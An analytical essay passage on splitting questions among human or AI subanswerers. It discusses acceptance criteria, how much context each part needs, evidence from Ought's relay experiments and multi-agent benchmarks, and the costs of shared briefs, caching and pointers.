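Unlike the requirements for a tank, which are fixed and can be measured by anyone, the criteria for a sepsis alarm trade off against each other. Suppose the hospital considers catching one case early to be worth ten false alerts. It gives one subanswerer the test "catches at least 70% of cases" and another "at most five false alerts per true one". Out of 100 cases, an alarm that just meets both limits catches 70 and produces 350 false alerts, for a net benefit equal to 35 cases. Another alarm catches 95 and produces 570 false alerts, for a net benefit of 38, but it fails the second test because it gives six false alerts per true one. So even if every alarm that passes both tests is worth having, the tests can reject good ones. The hospital could avoid this by asking both subanswerers for figures and letting one person weigh them, but then the criterion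 has stayed with the parent question.

Goals can also be compatible on most nights and conflict on a few. Van Lamsweerde calls goals divergent if some circumstance prevents them from all being met. Two nurses may be able to respond to every alert without ever leaving another patient unattended, until three emergencies happen at once. Testing each goal separately on an ordinary night would not reveal this conflict.

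Some criteria require the answers to be consistent with each other. One subanswerer could count false alerts by patient and report six for every true one, while another counts by prediction and works out how much nursing time each alert takes. Each answer could pass every test applied to it alone, but multiplying them would give a meaningless workload. The hospital has to decide how to count alerts before the work starts and put that in both briefs, or have somebody compare the answers afterwards.

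A finding in one part can change the right criterion for another. Suppose a hospital will accept five false alerts for each useful one. It expects every true alert to be useful, so it gives one subanswerer a limit of five false alerts per true alert. Another subanswerer then finds that the night staff already know about half of the patients correctly flagged. Only half the true alerts are useful, so the limit should fall to 2.5, and an alarm that passed with four false alerts per true alert should now fail. The original limit was derived correctly, but it depended on a fact that another subanswerer had been assigned to find.

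Lastly, a subanswerer can pass a test in a way that defeats its purpose. If the only requirement is a limit on false alerts, a supplier can meet it by raising the threshold until the alarm goes off only for patients who are plainly very ill, which tells the nurses nothing new. Requiring the alarm to also catch a minimum number of cases before the staff notice them would close this gap, but as with the waiting train, somebody has to see that a subgoal is missing.

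### When the criterion changes

If every brief states a criterion, changing the criterion means correcting every brief. After three rounds of four-way splitting, the hospital would have 84 briefs. If all of them mention the limit of five false alerts and the hospital lowers it to three, a 20-word correction to each adds only 1,680 words. Redoing the answers that relied on the old limit can take far more reading. If all 64 subanswerers at the bottom have to reread their material, they will read about another 105,000 words, more than the hospital's entire record. If only one of them used the limit, that person will reread about 1,600 words.

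How many parts a change affects depends on where the splits are. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program among programmers. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, then lists every resulting version in alphabetical order. The usual approach made each main step (input, shifting, alphabetising and output) a module. All the modules worked directly on the stored text, so changing how the program stored characters meant changing every module. In the alternative, one module stored the text and the others retrieved characters from it by position, so the same change affected only that module.

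Parnas therefore recommends starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and assigning each to one module that hides it from the rest. The hospital could do this by making "How many false alerts can the wards handle?" a separate subquestion. The people counting alerts would never see the limit, so a new staffing plan that changed it would not affect their work. But whoever splits the question has to predict what will change. Hiding the limit would not help if the hospital decided that alerts no longer count once treatment has begun, because everyone counting alerts would have to start again.

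Separation can also slow work down. Parnas warns that the second design could be much slower than the first, because its modules call each other so often, unless programmers build it in an unusual way. Subanswerers would be slowed in a similar way if they had to keep asking a colleague for the current limit.

Parnas also found that the second design mistakenly fixed the order of the shifted lines, although the rest of the program didn't need that. This ruled out simpler programs, such as one that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start. A local criterion can likewise be too strict, and a subanswerer who sees only the criterion can't tell.

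A statement of purpose usually stays valid for longer than a limit derived from it. In van Lamsweerde's experience, higher-level goals are more stable, because a requirement is only one way of achieving a goal. If a third nurse were hired, the aim of catching cases that night staff miss would still hold, but the limit of "at most two false alerts a shift" might not. A brief shortened to just the limit may therefore go out of date sooner than one that states the purpose.

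### One standard for a whole book

Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule to judge their book summaries. Labellers checked whether summaries at every level covered what was important, were accurate and made sense. They also considered whether a summary drew out larger themes, mainly at the higher levels. Because the tasks were so alike, one set of instructions and one model could serve the whole tree, and nobody had to derive separate criteria for each chapter.

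Decomposition saved each judge a great deal of time. On average, a labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and more than an hour to write a summary. For a passage at the bottom of the tree, reading took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took four minutes, and comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes. But the average book had about 200 such passages, so if people had written all the summaries, the bottom level alone would have taken almost 22 hours, longer than reading the whole book and summarising it. The saving depended on people judging only a sample of the steps.

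The whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, partly because labellers compared each summary only with the text directly below it, which at higher levels was a set of other summaries. If one of those contained an error, a faithful summary repeated the error and passed. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, as the chapter makes clear, but the model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, consulting the original where necessary. They chose the simpler test partly because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

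Better subanswerers would not have fixed everything. The coverage rule penalised minor details, which is sensible for a single chapter. But in some novels, love or resentment builds up through small details spread over many chapters. Each chapter's summary rightly omits them, so the final summary misses a main theme of the book. The fixed rule is unsound for such books because the final summary can fail even when every chapter summary meets the rule. The summaries also tended to read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

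### AI agents with acceptance tests

An AI agent may have an exact criterion and fail to pass it on. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, a lead agent delegates coding to a helper through two free-text messages. The lead agent's instructions specify the format of incoming files, down to three field names. It sometimes leaves this format out of the brief, which can make the finished program fail outright. Copying three field names would add only a few words, so the length of the brief can't explain the omission. A single agent that reads the specification and writes the code avoids this handoff.

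*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind paper that proposes "contract-first decomposition", describes a much more formal arrangement. Besides the agreed test for each subtask, the specification would cover resource limits, how often to report progress, and proof of the recipient's abilities. Since people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise rubric, there would also be a period for challenges and a panel to settle them. This takes effort, and the paper acknowledges that short, low-stakes, predictable tasks may not be worth delegating this way.

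The framework is a proposal, not an experiment. It splits a task until every piece is verifiable, but verifiable pieces do not necessarily add up to the original task. For example, "Is that false-alarm rate acceptable?" might be split into counting alerts per shift, measuring minutes per alert and counting nurses on duty. A checker could verify all three results and still not know whether the rate was acceptable.

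*ScopeAct* (2026) tests a simpler arrangement in a system for operating mobile apps, where a leading model delegates the choice of actions to another model under a "Delegation Contract". Removing the contract reduced the success rate from 96.3% to 79.9% when the system had extra steps available, and from 81.0% to 72.4% under the official step limit. The comparison removes the whole contract, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from any acceptance criterion in it.

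Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the criterion in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*. In their system, VeriMAP, GPT-4.1 splits a task into parts and writes tests for each, some as short programs and some in ordinary language. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, does the parts without seeing the root task. A subanswer must pass all its tests. If it still fails after three attempts, GPT-4.1 makes a new plan. They compared VeriMAP with a similar system whose checker judged subanswers only by the subtask's instruction.

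| Task | Checker with the instruction only | Checker with the planner's tests | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several searches | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Short programs | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Harder programs | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

The tests raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on the two hardest sets of tasks. They were also short, averaging under 200 characters when written in ordinary language and under 400 when written as programs. The whole system typically cost around a tenth of a cent more per task than GPT-4.1 alone. So a stronger model that understands the whole task can put much of what matters into a few lines for a weaker one. On olympiad mathematics, though, the system did hardly better than the stronger model alone.

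Part of the gain came from replanning after a failure. When Xu, Mitra and colleagues allowed only one plan, the advantage on harder programs shrank from 12 points to under three. Replanning did not help the system without tests on those tasks, probably because the planner can learn much more about what went wrong from a failed test than from a general verdict. The comparison also can't show whether the benefit comes from having a criterion or from having one that a computer can run, since most of the tests for programs and mathematics were code.

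On questions that needed several searches, nearly all the planner's tests were in ordinary language, and they barely helped. When two other models were the planners, the tests lowered accuracy, from 65.8% to 55.8% with OpenAI's o3 and from 79.0% to 64.6% with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the same questions correctly on its own. Xu, Mitra and colleagues suggest that when a model can already solve a problem well, writing a good plan for others may be harder than solving it.

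## The view that enough context is most of the problem

Planning work for others is hard partly because the planner has to foresee what each person will need to know. Premise 4 was that writing a brief with enough context is a large share of the problem. The strong form of this premise is that a subanswerer has to understand nearly the whole problem to know what a part is for and which surprises matter. Someone who understood that much could answer the root question directly, so there would be little point in splitting it.

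The strong form is plausible because people working on a subquestion can come across facts that nobody anticipated. Suppose the person counting the sepsis alarm's false alerts notices that blood-test results reach the hospital's computer an hour late at weekends. The delay doesn't change the count, so someone who knows only the question has no reason to mention it. But in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, timely warnings typically came just two hours before the onset of sepsis, and an hour's delay would take up half that time. A statement of purpose would tell the subanswerer that the hospital wants early warnings, but the delay would still look harmless to anyone who didn't know how early the warnings come. The writer of the brief would have included that fact only if they had guessed that somebody might come across late blood tests.

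### Ten engineers with overlapping knowledge

In a 2022 debate about using decomposition to make AI safe, an engineer defended the strong view from experience on many design teams. The engineer said that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone. But members of the engineer's teams had to explain things to each other constantly, until each understood much of what the others were doing, because abstractions leak. An abstraction is a simplified description of a part that lets others use it without knowing how it works. It leaks when a detail it omits turns out to matter.

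In one job, the engineer sketched algorithms, calculated how much of the transmitted signal would reach the receiver, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed. The engineer claimed no special skill at any of these. But the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared when somebody realised that the users needed something slightly different. Only someone who knew about both areas could find such a fix.

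The engineer added that a hundred people, each spending a tenth of the time, could not replace the ten. For example, if it took six weeks to learn what everyone else was doing, a person working for a full year would spend about 12% of their time on it, but a person working for a tenth of a year would have just over five weeks and would leave before finishing. This is one person's account of work in which the parts affect each other physically, and nobody measured how much the team's knowledge overlapped. It is still a good description of how the need for context can keep people from dividing work successfully, even when everyone is competent and willing to help.

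Another participant, a critic of decomposition as a route to safe AI, accepted that people divide many problems well, but argued that a safety scheme relying on decomposition fails if it meets even one subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial. Such a scheme has to divide each subproblem, then divide the pieces. If people could safely divide 99% of subproblems, a scheme that had to divide 200 unrelated ones would divide them all safely only 13% of the time.

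However, an indivisible subproblem defeats decomposition only if it is also too big for one answerer. People can stop splitting once one person can handle a piece, and a person with a month can handle far more than a person with 15 minutes. The critic's argument is therefore strongest against schemes that require tiny contributions. It also applies when even an expert with plenty of time could not understand the indivisible piece, which may happen with the work of very capable AI systems.

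The critic's most direct evidence about purpose comes from ordinary business. An owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but relies for the law on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The critic expects that an owner with legal expertise would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together, and reports having seen the same with product designers who can also program. This gap persists even though businesses have long had strong financial reasons to close it.

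This is a plausible case of handoff loss, but it compares the pair with someone who already has both kinds of knowledge. Most owners would have to study law for years to become that person, and hiring a lawyer takes much less effort, even if the contract is somewhat worse. The pair's worse result therefore doesn't show that explaining the purpose takes more effort than dividing the work saves.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

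In 2018, Ought tested how much people could achieve with very little time to acquire context. Volunteers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player saw only the problem. Every ten minutes, a new player took over the shared notes and code editor, until somebody found the answer. The players could organise the work as they liked. One player working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

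According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours in total. They solved four.

That is nearly 12 hours of work for each solution, but the other 36 problems cannot all be counted as failures of decomposition. The average problem received seven attempts, or 70 minutes. Fifteen problems received at most four attempts, or 40 minutes, and a person working alone might not have finished in that time either. Ought also points out that some players could not have solved the problems by themselves. Players usually needed several attempts to learn to leave their work in good order for the next person, and few came back that often.

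The players' experiences are more informative than the score. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, the player spent all ten minutes reading the problem and the notes. The same player made the most progress when the notes included a step that made sense by itself. For one problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a player could do in ten minutes without knowing its purpose or understanding the rest of the problem.

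The longest relay had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. The players made substantial progress, but one line of their program recorded the first digit of each number wrongly, and the error was still there at the end. A player had to understand both the problem and the program to find it, and ten minutes was too short for that. The line would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know what the program was supposed to do. This is the relays' best example of a surprise that only someone with most of the context could recognise.

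Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which groups of seven to ten people answered questions by writing subquestions for each other. Most of the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and most sessions limited each contribution to about 90 seconds. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one or two hours, which is at least six times as long. The organisers thought that the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. They suspected that the rush had made the task harder than necessary, and became more hopeful about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, instead of limiting the time.

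### Why short shifts are the hardest test

Before anyone had played the relay game, an AI safety researcher forecast that solving one difficult problem by relay would take more than 50 times as long as solving it alone, or more than 250 hours of work by 1,500 players. The researcher doubted that the group would ever solve it unless one player was an expert who could do it alone in under ten minutes. Explaining is difficult, the researcher noted, even between two copies of the same person if only one of them knows the answer. A 45-minute problem seemed much more manageable, although the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer from the problem statement. According to a second-hand account of the games, players did sometimes succeed this way.

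The results fit the forecast's general pessimism, but a relay of 41 players can't test a prediction about 1,500 players. The researcher later recalled being much more hopeful about 30-minute shifts, even for somewhat harder problems, but could find no record of saying so in advance.

There is a good reason to expect longer shifts to help, because each player has to read before doing anything useful. Suppose it takes four minutes to read the problem, and that every ten minutes of useful work adds one minute of notes for later players to read. After W minutes of useful work, a new player needs 4 + W/10 minutes to catch up. Progress stops when catching up takes the whole shift. For a shift of T minutes, this happens when

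W = 10(T − 4)

Players with ten-minute shifts can do at most 60 minutes of useful work between them, however many take part. With 30-minute shifts, the limit is 260 minutes.

| Useful work the problem needs | One person alone | Ten-minute shifts | Thirty-minute shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 39 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 49 minutes | 139 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 94 minutes | never finished | 134 minutes |

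The figures are invented, but similar ones would make a ten-minute relay look hopeless on problems that a 30-minute relay could solve with a modest loss. Better notes would also help. If every ten minutes of work added only half a minute of reading, the limit for ten-minute shifts would double to 120 minutes. Ought found it helpful for players to spend part of their turn simplifying the notes and restating the problem for the next person. This takes time away from the problem itself, so it is worthwhile only if enough players are still to come.

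The relays are therefore weak evidence about people who have a day to work, and about AI agents, which can read ten pages in seconds. Agents are limited by how much text they can use well, and in the median coding session that Rong He recorded, the agent already read roughly 15,000 words.

### Interfaces smaller than the parts behind them

Defenders of decomposition reply that people usually need only the interface, which describes what passes between the parts, and rarely need to know how the other parts work. Take a software project of 900,000 lines, written by a hundred amateurs who work 30 hours a week and can each write 50 correct lines an hour on their own. They would need far longer than the six weeks this rate implies, because each line is harder to write when it might affect any of the others. But if the project is divided into three parts of 300,000 lines, and each team sees only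 its own part and a description of its interface with each of the other two, the work is only slightly harder than three separate projects of that size. If each description takes 3,000 lines, a team reads 6,000 lines about the rest of the project, which is less than 1% of the project's total length.

This is a counterexample to the strong view if such divisions exist. The person who devised the 900,000-line example conceded that real divisions are seldom so clean, and that finding a good one is part of the work. One division in the relays was clean, since the player who wrote the prime test needed to know only that the function should take a number and return yes or no. Another was leaky, because the players who inherited the wrong first digit depended on a detail that no description of the program's parts would have mentioned.

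A related suggestion is to use the length of each part's answer, counting only what the rest of the problem needs, as a measure of how well a problem divides. An hour's thought about a chess position may produce dozens of ideas that nobody could summarise briefly. But if the subquestion is how good one particular bishop move is, the rest of the problem may need only the conclusion that the move is terrible, however much analysis it took to reach it.

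That helps the person who assembles the answers, but a subquestion with a short answer can still need a long brief. To judge the bishop move, a subanswerer needs the position of every piece. Chess is an easy case because the whole position fits on one line and includes nearly everything that matters about earlier play. "Is that false-alarm rate acceptable?" has an even shorter answer, yes or no, but the context it requires is spread across staff rotas, incident reports and a contract. Premise 4 is about what goes into a subquestion, so short answers can't refute it.

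### A protocol for identical copies

Briefing AI subanswerers might take less work than briefing human colleagues. The researcher who predicted the slow relay was more optimistic about AI systems than about people. If every subanswerer is a copy of the same model, they can all follow a detailed protocol for dividing questions and reporting answers that somebody has worked out once, whereas every new employee in a human organisation has to learn the protocol. The researcher added that the copies would have less office politics, and that an AI system could imitate an organisation far larger than any that people could form.

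The critic accepted the argument about protocols but wanted designers to make it central to their proposals and test it on people immediately. The critic rejected the other two arguments. Most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help, so removing selfish motives would leave much of the difficulty of coordination, and models that imitate humans would have human habits too. As for size, human organisations seem to get worse at coordinating as they grow, and nobody has given a good reason to expect this to reverse at enormous scale.

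The relays partly support the protocol argument. Players gradually developed labels for notes that others could skip, and habits such as keeping a list of tasks and writing tests for each finished part. A fixed protocol could have supplied all of these from the first shift. But a protocol covers only what is common to many problems. It can specify where a subanswerer should look for the purpose and how to report a surprise, but it can't include facts specific to one problem, such as the delay in this hospital's blood tests.

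Another reply is that AI labour is cheap, so a system can spend most of its effort on coordination. This answers the objection about total work, but not the one about the load on each answerer.

### Markets and production lines

People also divide some very large problems with hardly any briefing. Workers on a production line can fit a door without knowing who will buy the car. In a competitive market, a baker can buy flour without explaining what it is for. The critic agreed that production lines and markets for interchangeable products divide problems well. The disagreement is about whether such cases are typical of the questions people would want to split for AI safety.

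Prices work because they compress a lot of context into one number. At the start of the covid pandemic, the members of one house spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a price of one dollar, which a housemate paid the others for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. To set the price, they estimated how much an infection would cost each person in the house and added up the results. After that, anyone could decide whether a dinner was worth the risk without asking the others, and the arguments largely stopped.

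The housemates trusted each other and wanted roughly the same thing, so the price mainly conveyed information. It was an extremely short intent summary, which worked because a given amount of risk did the household the same harm whether it came from a dinner or a haircut. The hospital could try to set a price on false alerts too, but a single price would often mislead, because a false alert on a quiet afternoon wastes a few minutes while one during three simultaneous emergencies could lead to a death. Markets and production lines are evidence that parts need little context when their products are interchangeable or precisely specified, but they provide little evidence about parts whose value depends on what happens in the others.

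Whole companies are poor evidence either way. They employ many people on one product, which would make no sense if nobody could divide the work. But an employee who spends two weeks learning the background and stays for two years has spent only 2% of that time on it, and most employees keep absorbing context from colleagues long after the first two weeks.

### Tasks with a single link between their parts

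The dispute is hard to settle with examples, since each side can always find more. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes something researchers can count. It treats an AI agent's work on a task as a graph whose points are the agent's steps. Two steps are linked if removing the earlier one from the agent's history would make its action at the later one noticeably worse. A link is a bridge if cutting it would separate the graph into two pieces. The bridges are the places to split the task, because only one earlier result has to cross each of them.

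The rule can reduce the amount of text that agents process. Suppose each step of a 20-step task adds one unit of text, and an agent rereads all the earlier text at each step. A single agent rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 units. If a bridge joins the tenth step to the eleventh, two agents can do ten steps each and reread 45 units apiece. The second agent also rereads the one result it needs from the first at each of its ten steps, which adds 10 units, for a total of 100. Yuan and colleagues prove that a split at a bridge never increases this total, because a single agent would reread that result at the same steps, along with everything else. The proof assumes that somebody knows the whole graph in advance, and it doesn't count the text of the instructions that each new agent needs.

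In practice, nobody knows the graph until the task is over. They therefore built SAIGE, a system that tries to predict bridges as it works and creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. They compared it with a single agent and with three general-purpose methods for organising teams of agents, none of which looks for bridges. All the multi-agent systems could use up to four agents, and subagents could not create more. The table gives each system's scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, followed by the number of input tokens it processed, in millions.

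| Tasks | Single agent | General-purpose teams | Splits at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at a computer's command line | 76.7 (475) | 67.5 to 71.5 (533 to 621) | 75.5 (501) |
| Writing a whole code library from a description | 48.7 (1,408) | 41.0 to 47.4 (1,380 to 1,562) | 49.2 (1,282) |
| Research reports | 51.5 (2,805) | 48.4 to 54.4 (3,240 to 3,895) | 55.2 (2,745) |
| Everyday tasks with several instructions | 53.6 (189) | 52.7 to 65.9 (218 to 233) | 71.8 (185) |

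Every general-purpose team did worse than the single agent on both kinds of programming task, and the teams also processed 12% to 31% more input on command-line work. Splitting at predicted bridges avoided most of the damage on programming tasks but brought almost no benefit there, although it raised the score by 18 points on everyday tasks. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed the same pattern. The single agent scored higher on both kinds of programming task, and the bridge-based system scored higher on the other two kinds of task.

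On research and everyday tasks, the gains were much more in quality than in cost. The bridge-based system processed about 2% less input than the single agent on both, but it wrote 20 million tokens against 7 million on the research reports, and 3 million against 2 million on the everyday tasks. It was probably more expensive overall, because writing text costs more than reading it. Its advantage was that each agent had less to keep track of. The single agent typically failed on these tasks by losing track of what remained to be done and stopping too early.

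Yuan and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by their structure. In one command-line run that they examined, many steps depended on results from much earlier. In one everyday run, most steps depended only on the steps just before them. The everyday tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, and cutting that many links leaves 3.82 pieces. The system did best on them when it could use up to four agents:

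| Maximum number of agents | Score on everyday tasks | Input tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 165 |
| 3 | 69.3 | 172 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 185 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 239 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 352 |

The match between four pieces and four agents is suggestive, but four may simply suit this system, since the score also peaked at four agents on the research reports, for which the paper gives no number of bridges. The researchers base their explanation of why programming is different on an analysis they did after seeing the results, and they illustrate it with only one run of each kind. How well a system predicts bridges also doesn't fully explain its score. On everyday tasks, one general-purpose team scored 12 points lower than SAIGE, though it was nearly as reliable at dividing the work at about the right places, by a measure that combines missed and false bridges.

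Their example of a failed split is the most revealing evidence for the strong view. The task was to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor of an unusual type. An early step was to find out how the simulator arranges its memory, and a later step was to choose the settings for building the game. The system overlooked the link between these steps, so the agent that built the game never learned about the memory and kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem. Another agent kept rebuilding and testing the game, and neither made progress.

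A sentence or two about the simulator's memory would probably have supplied the missing context, so the brief did not have to be a large share of the problem. The difficulty was knowing that the builder needed this fact, out of everything the agents had learned about the simulator. In tightly coupled work, a subanswerer may need only a little of the context, but the person who writes the brief may need nearly all of it to choose the right part. Sending everything instead would make premise 4 true.

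### How much context different problems need

Counting links doesn't directly show what share of the parent problem each part needs as context, because a single link could carry one number or a 50-page report. The evidence still allows rough guesses about how that share varies between problems.

| Kind of problem | What a part needs from the rest | Rough context share |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in a puzzle with a fixed strategy | The current position | Close to zero |
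| Searches and test runs within a coding task | A brief of 45 to 440 words | Up to about 3% |
| Everyday tasks with a few separable pieces | The result of one earlier step | A few per cent, if the steps are of similar size and there are dozens of them |
| Judging a claim about a written review | One short correction, or remarks scattered throughout | About 6% in easy cases, most of the review in hard ones |
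| Finding an error in a half-finished program | The problem, the program and the reasons for its design | Probably more than half |

The last row comes from the players' descriptions, since nobody measured it. Even so, the range is too wide for any single answer. At 3%, briefs add little, but at over half, the parts of a two-way split never get smaller.

The kind of work is also only a rough guide to how much context is needed. Programming appears in the table both as work that needs almost no context and as work that needs most of it. Gu and Lin's helpers needed only about 45 words to search a program's files, but a change to the code in one place can break something elsewhere. Research may be similar. Finding out what ten studies report is easy to divide, but somebody has to notice that two of them disagree because they define sepsis differently.

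The strong view is therefore right about tightly coupled problems, but not about all problems. Most large questions probably have both tightly and loosely coupled parts, so it makes sense to divide the loose parts and leave the tight ones whole. The hospital can ask separate people to count false alerts, find out how many nurses work at night, and summarise the supplier's contract. But if the cancer ward gets too many alerts, one person should decide whether to raise the alarm's threshold, add a nurse or renegotiate the contract, because each choice changes the case for the other two. That person might need to read 10,000 words of findings and original records, which would take 40 minutes instead of almost seven hours.

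## Sharing context or fetching it on demand

Subanswerers can share one brief, or start with very little context and look up or ask for the rest. The argument from briefing costs assumes instead that each subanswerer gets a separate brief before the work starts.

### One brief for fifty subanswerers

Suppose the hospital divides its 100,000-word record among 50 people, 2,000 words each, and gives them all the same 2,000-word brief about the decision, the counting rules and how the wards work at night. If the brief takes four hours to write, 50 separate briefs of that length would take 200 hours. Each person still needs eight minutes to read the shared brief, which adds up to 6 hours and 40 minutes for all 50, as long as one person would need to read the entire record.

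If k people split S words of material evenly and each also reads a shared brief of B words, each reads S/k + B words, and together they read S + kB.

| People | Words each | Time each | Total words read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 48 minutes | 120,000 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 16 minutes | 200,000 |
| 200 | 2,500 | 10 minutes | 500,000 |

Going from 50 people to 200 saves each of them six minutes and adds 20 hours of reading in total. A shared brief also includes material that many readers don't need. If each of the 50 uses only a quarter of it, they spend a total of five hours reading the rest.

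For AI subanswerers, the same reading costs very little. At about 0.75 English words per token, the estimate on Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the brief is about 2,700 tokens long. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens, so reading 50 copies of the brief would cost 53 cents. Human readers paid $30 an hour would cost $200. Text the model writes costs five times as much as text it reads, so one brief would cost about 5 cents to write and 50 separate ones $2.67, which means that sharing a brief saves money here too, but hardly enough to matter.

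An agent can also avoid repeating a briefing by resuming a helper that already has the relevant context. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents delegate, instructs the lead agent to do this where possible instead of starting a new helper.

### Copying the whole context

At these prices, the hospital could skip the brief and give every AI subanswerer everything the asker has read. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts fresh, but a "fork" inherits everything in the parent's context. With a fork, the asker doesn't have to choose what to include, and so can't leave out the supplier's contract.

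Caching makes copying much cheaper. A language model processes text from the beginning, so two requests that start with the same words need the same computation up to the point where they differ. A provider can store the results and charge less when a later request reuses them. For Claude Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, but each reuse costs $0.20 per million.

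The hospital's record is about 133,000 tokens long. Sending it to 50 subanswerers costs $26.67 without caching. With caching, the first request costs 67 cents and the other 49 together cost $1.31, a total of $1.97. A stronger model need not cost much more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens for new input, twice the price of Opus 5.5, but the same $0.20 for cached text.

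The discount applies only if the shared text comes first and is identical in every request, so each subquestion has to go at the end. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that editing a context invalidates the cache for everything after the edit.

Subanswerers that work in many steps pay for the context again at each step. If each of the 50 takes 20 steps, the cached record costs about $27, compared with about $2 if each carries only the common brief and its own 2,000 words. Both figures exclude anything the subanswerers write or look up. In the recorded sessions that Park and colleagues studied, rereading cached context made up as much as 73% of the cost of long runs. They also recalculated the cost of their own test runs as if each independent subtask had carried only the earlier steps it depended on. This would have cut the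 cost by 2% in the shortest runs and 30% in the longest. A live system would probably save less, because they identified these dependencies only after the runs had finished.

Copying the record adds $25, less than the hospital would pay one person for an hour, so price is seldom a good reason not to do it. The better reason is that every subanswerer must again read the whole record. Fifty people would need 333 hours to do that, and a checker with 15 minutes gains nothing from receiving it. A model that can take in 133,000 tokens may still lose track of what matters, as gpt-oss-20b did with an instruction 63,000 tokens back. Copying also passes on the asker's hopes and mistakes, which is a drawback when the recipient is a checker. The handbook recommends a fork for continuing the same reasoning elsewhere and a fresh subagent for independent judgment.

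### Pointers

In 2018, Ought described a way to give people access to material without making them read it. Its answerers had 15 minutes each, so nobody could ask one of them why the hero of a novel crashed his car if the question had to contain the novel. Ought's solution was the pointer, a reference that a reader can open or leave closed. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The asker writes "Is that false-alarm rate acceptable?" and attaches pointers to the staff rotas, the incident reports, the supplier's contract and the validation studies.
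2. The subanswerer sees the question and a list of closed pointers.
3. The subanswerer opens the rotas, which may contain further closed pointers, such as one for each ward.
4. If the subanswerer needs help, they write a subquestion of their own and attach any of the pointers, including ones they have never opened.
5. The answer can contain pointers too, so the asker can receive a long result and read only part of it.

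Passing on an unopened pointer lets people coordinate work on material they haven't read. In Ought's example, somebody arranges for others to apply an operation to every item in a list without knowing what the operation does or what the items are.

Pointers still take some reading, because the subanswerer has to look through the labels. Suppose the hospital's record consists of 100 documents of 1,000 words, each with a 12-word label. A subanswerer who reads every label and opens three documents reads 4,200 words, which takes about 17 minutes. If the hospital sorts the documents into ten folders of ten, and the three documents are in different folders, the subanswerer reads the ten folder labels, the 30 document labels in those three folders, and the three documents. That is 3,480 words, or just under 14 minutes. Good labels take work, but the hospital writes them once for all its subquestions.

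### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a related method for AI systems. The method stores a long text in a programming environment, outside the model's context. At first, the model receives only basic information, such as the text's length, its first few words and how to access the rest. It then writes short programs that search the text, print small extracts or send sections to other models with a question. The programs store the results, and the model sees only a short part of anything they print. The model repeats this process until it has an answer.

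The main tests used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the helper. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Task | Reading the text directly | Text stored outside, no helpers | Text stored outside, with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 0 (text too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
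| Labelling and counting items in a dataset | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Finding matching pairs of items | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement came from storing the text outside the context. Some of the code and all of the document collections were too long for GPT-5 to read directly. Helpers made a bigger difference on the last two tasks, which depend on nearly every line of the text. Costs varied widely. The typical run was cheaper than reading the text directly, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

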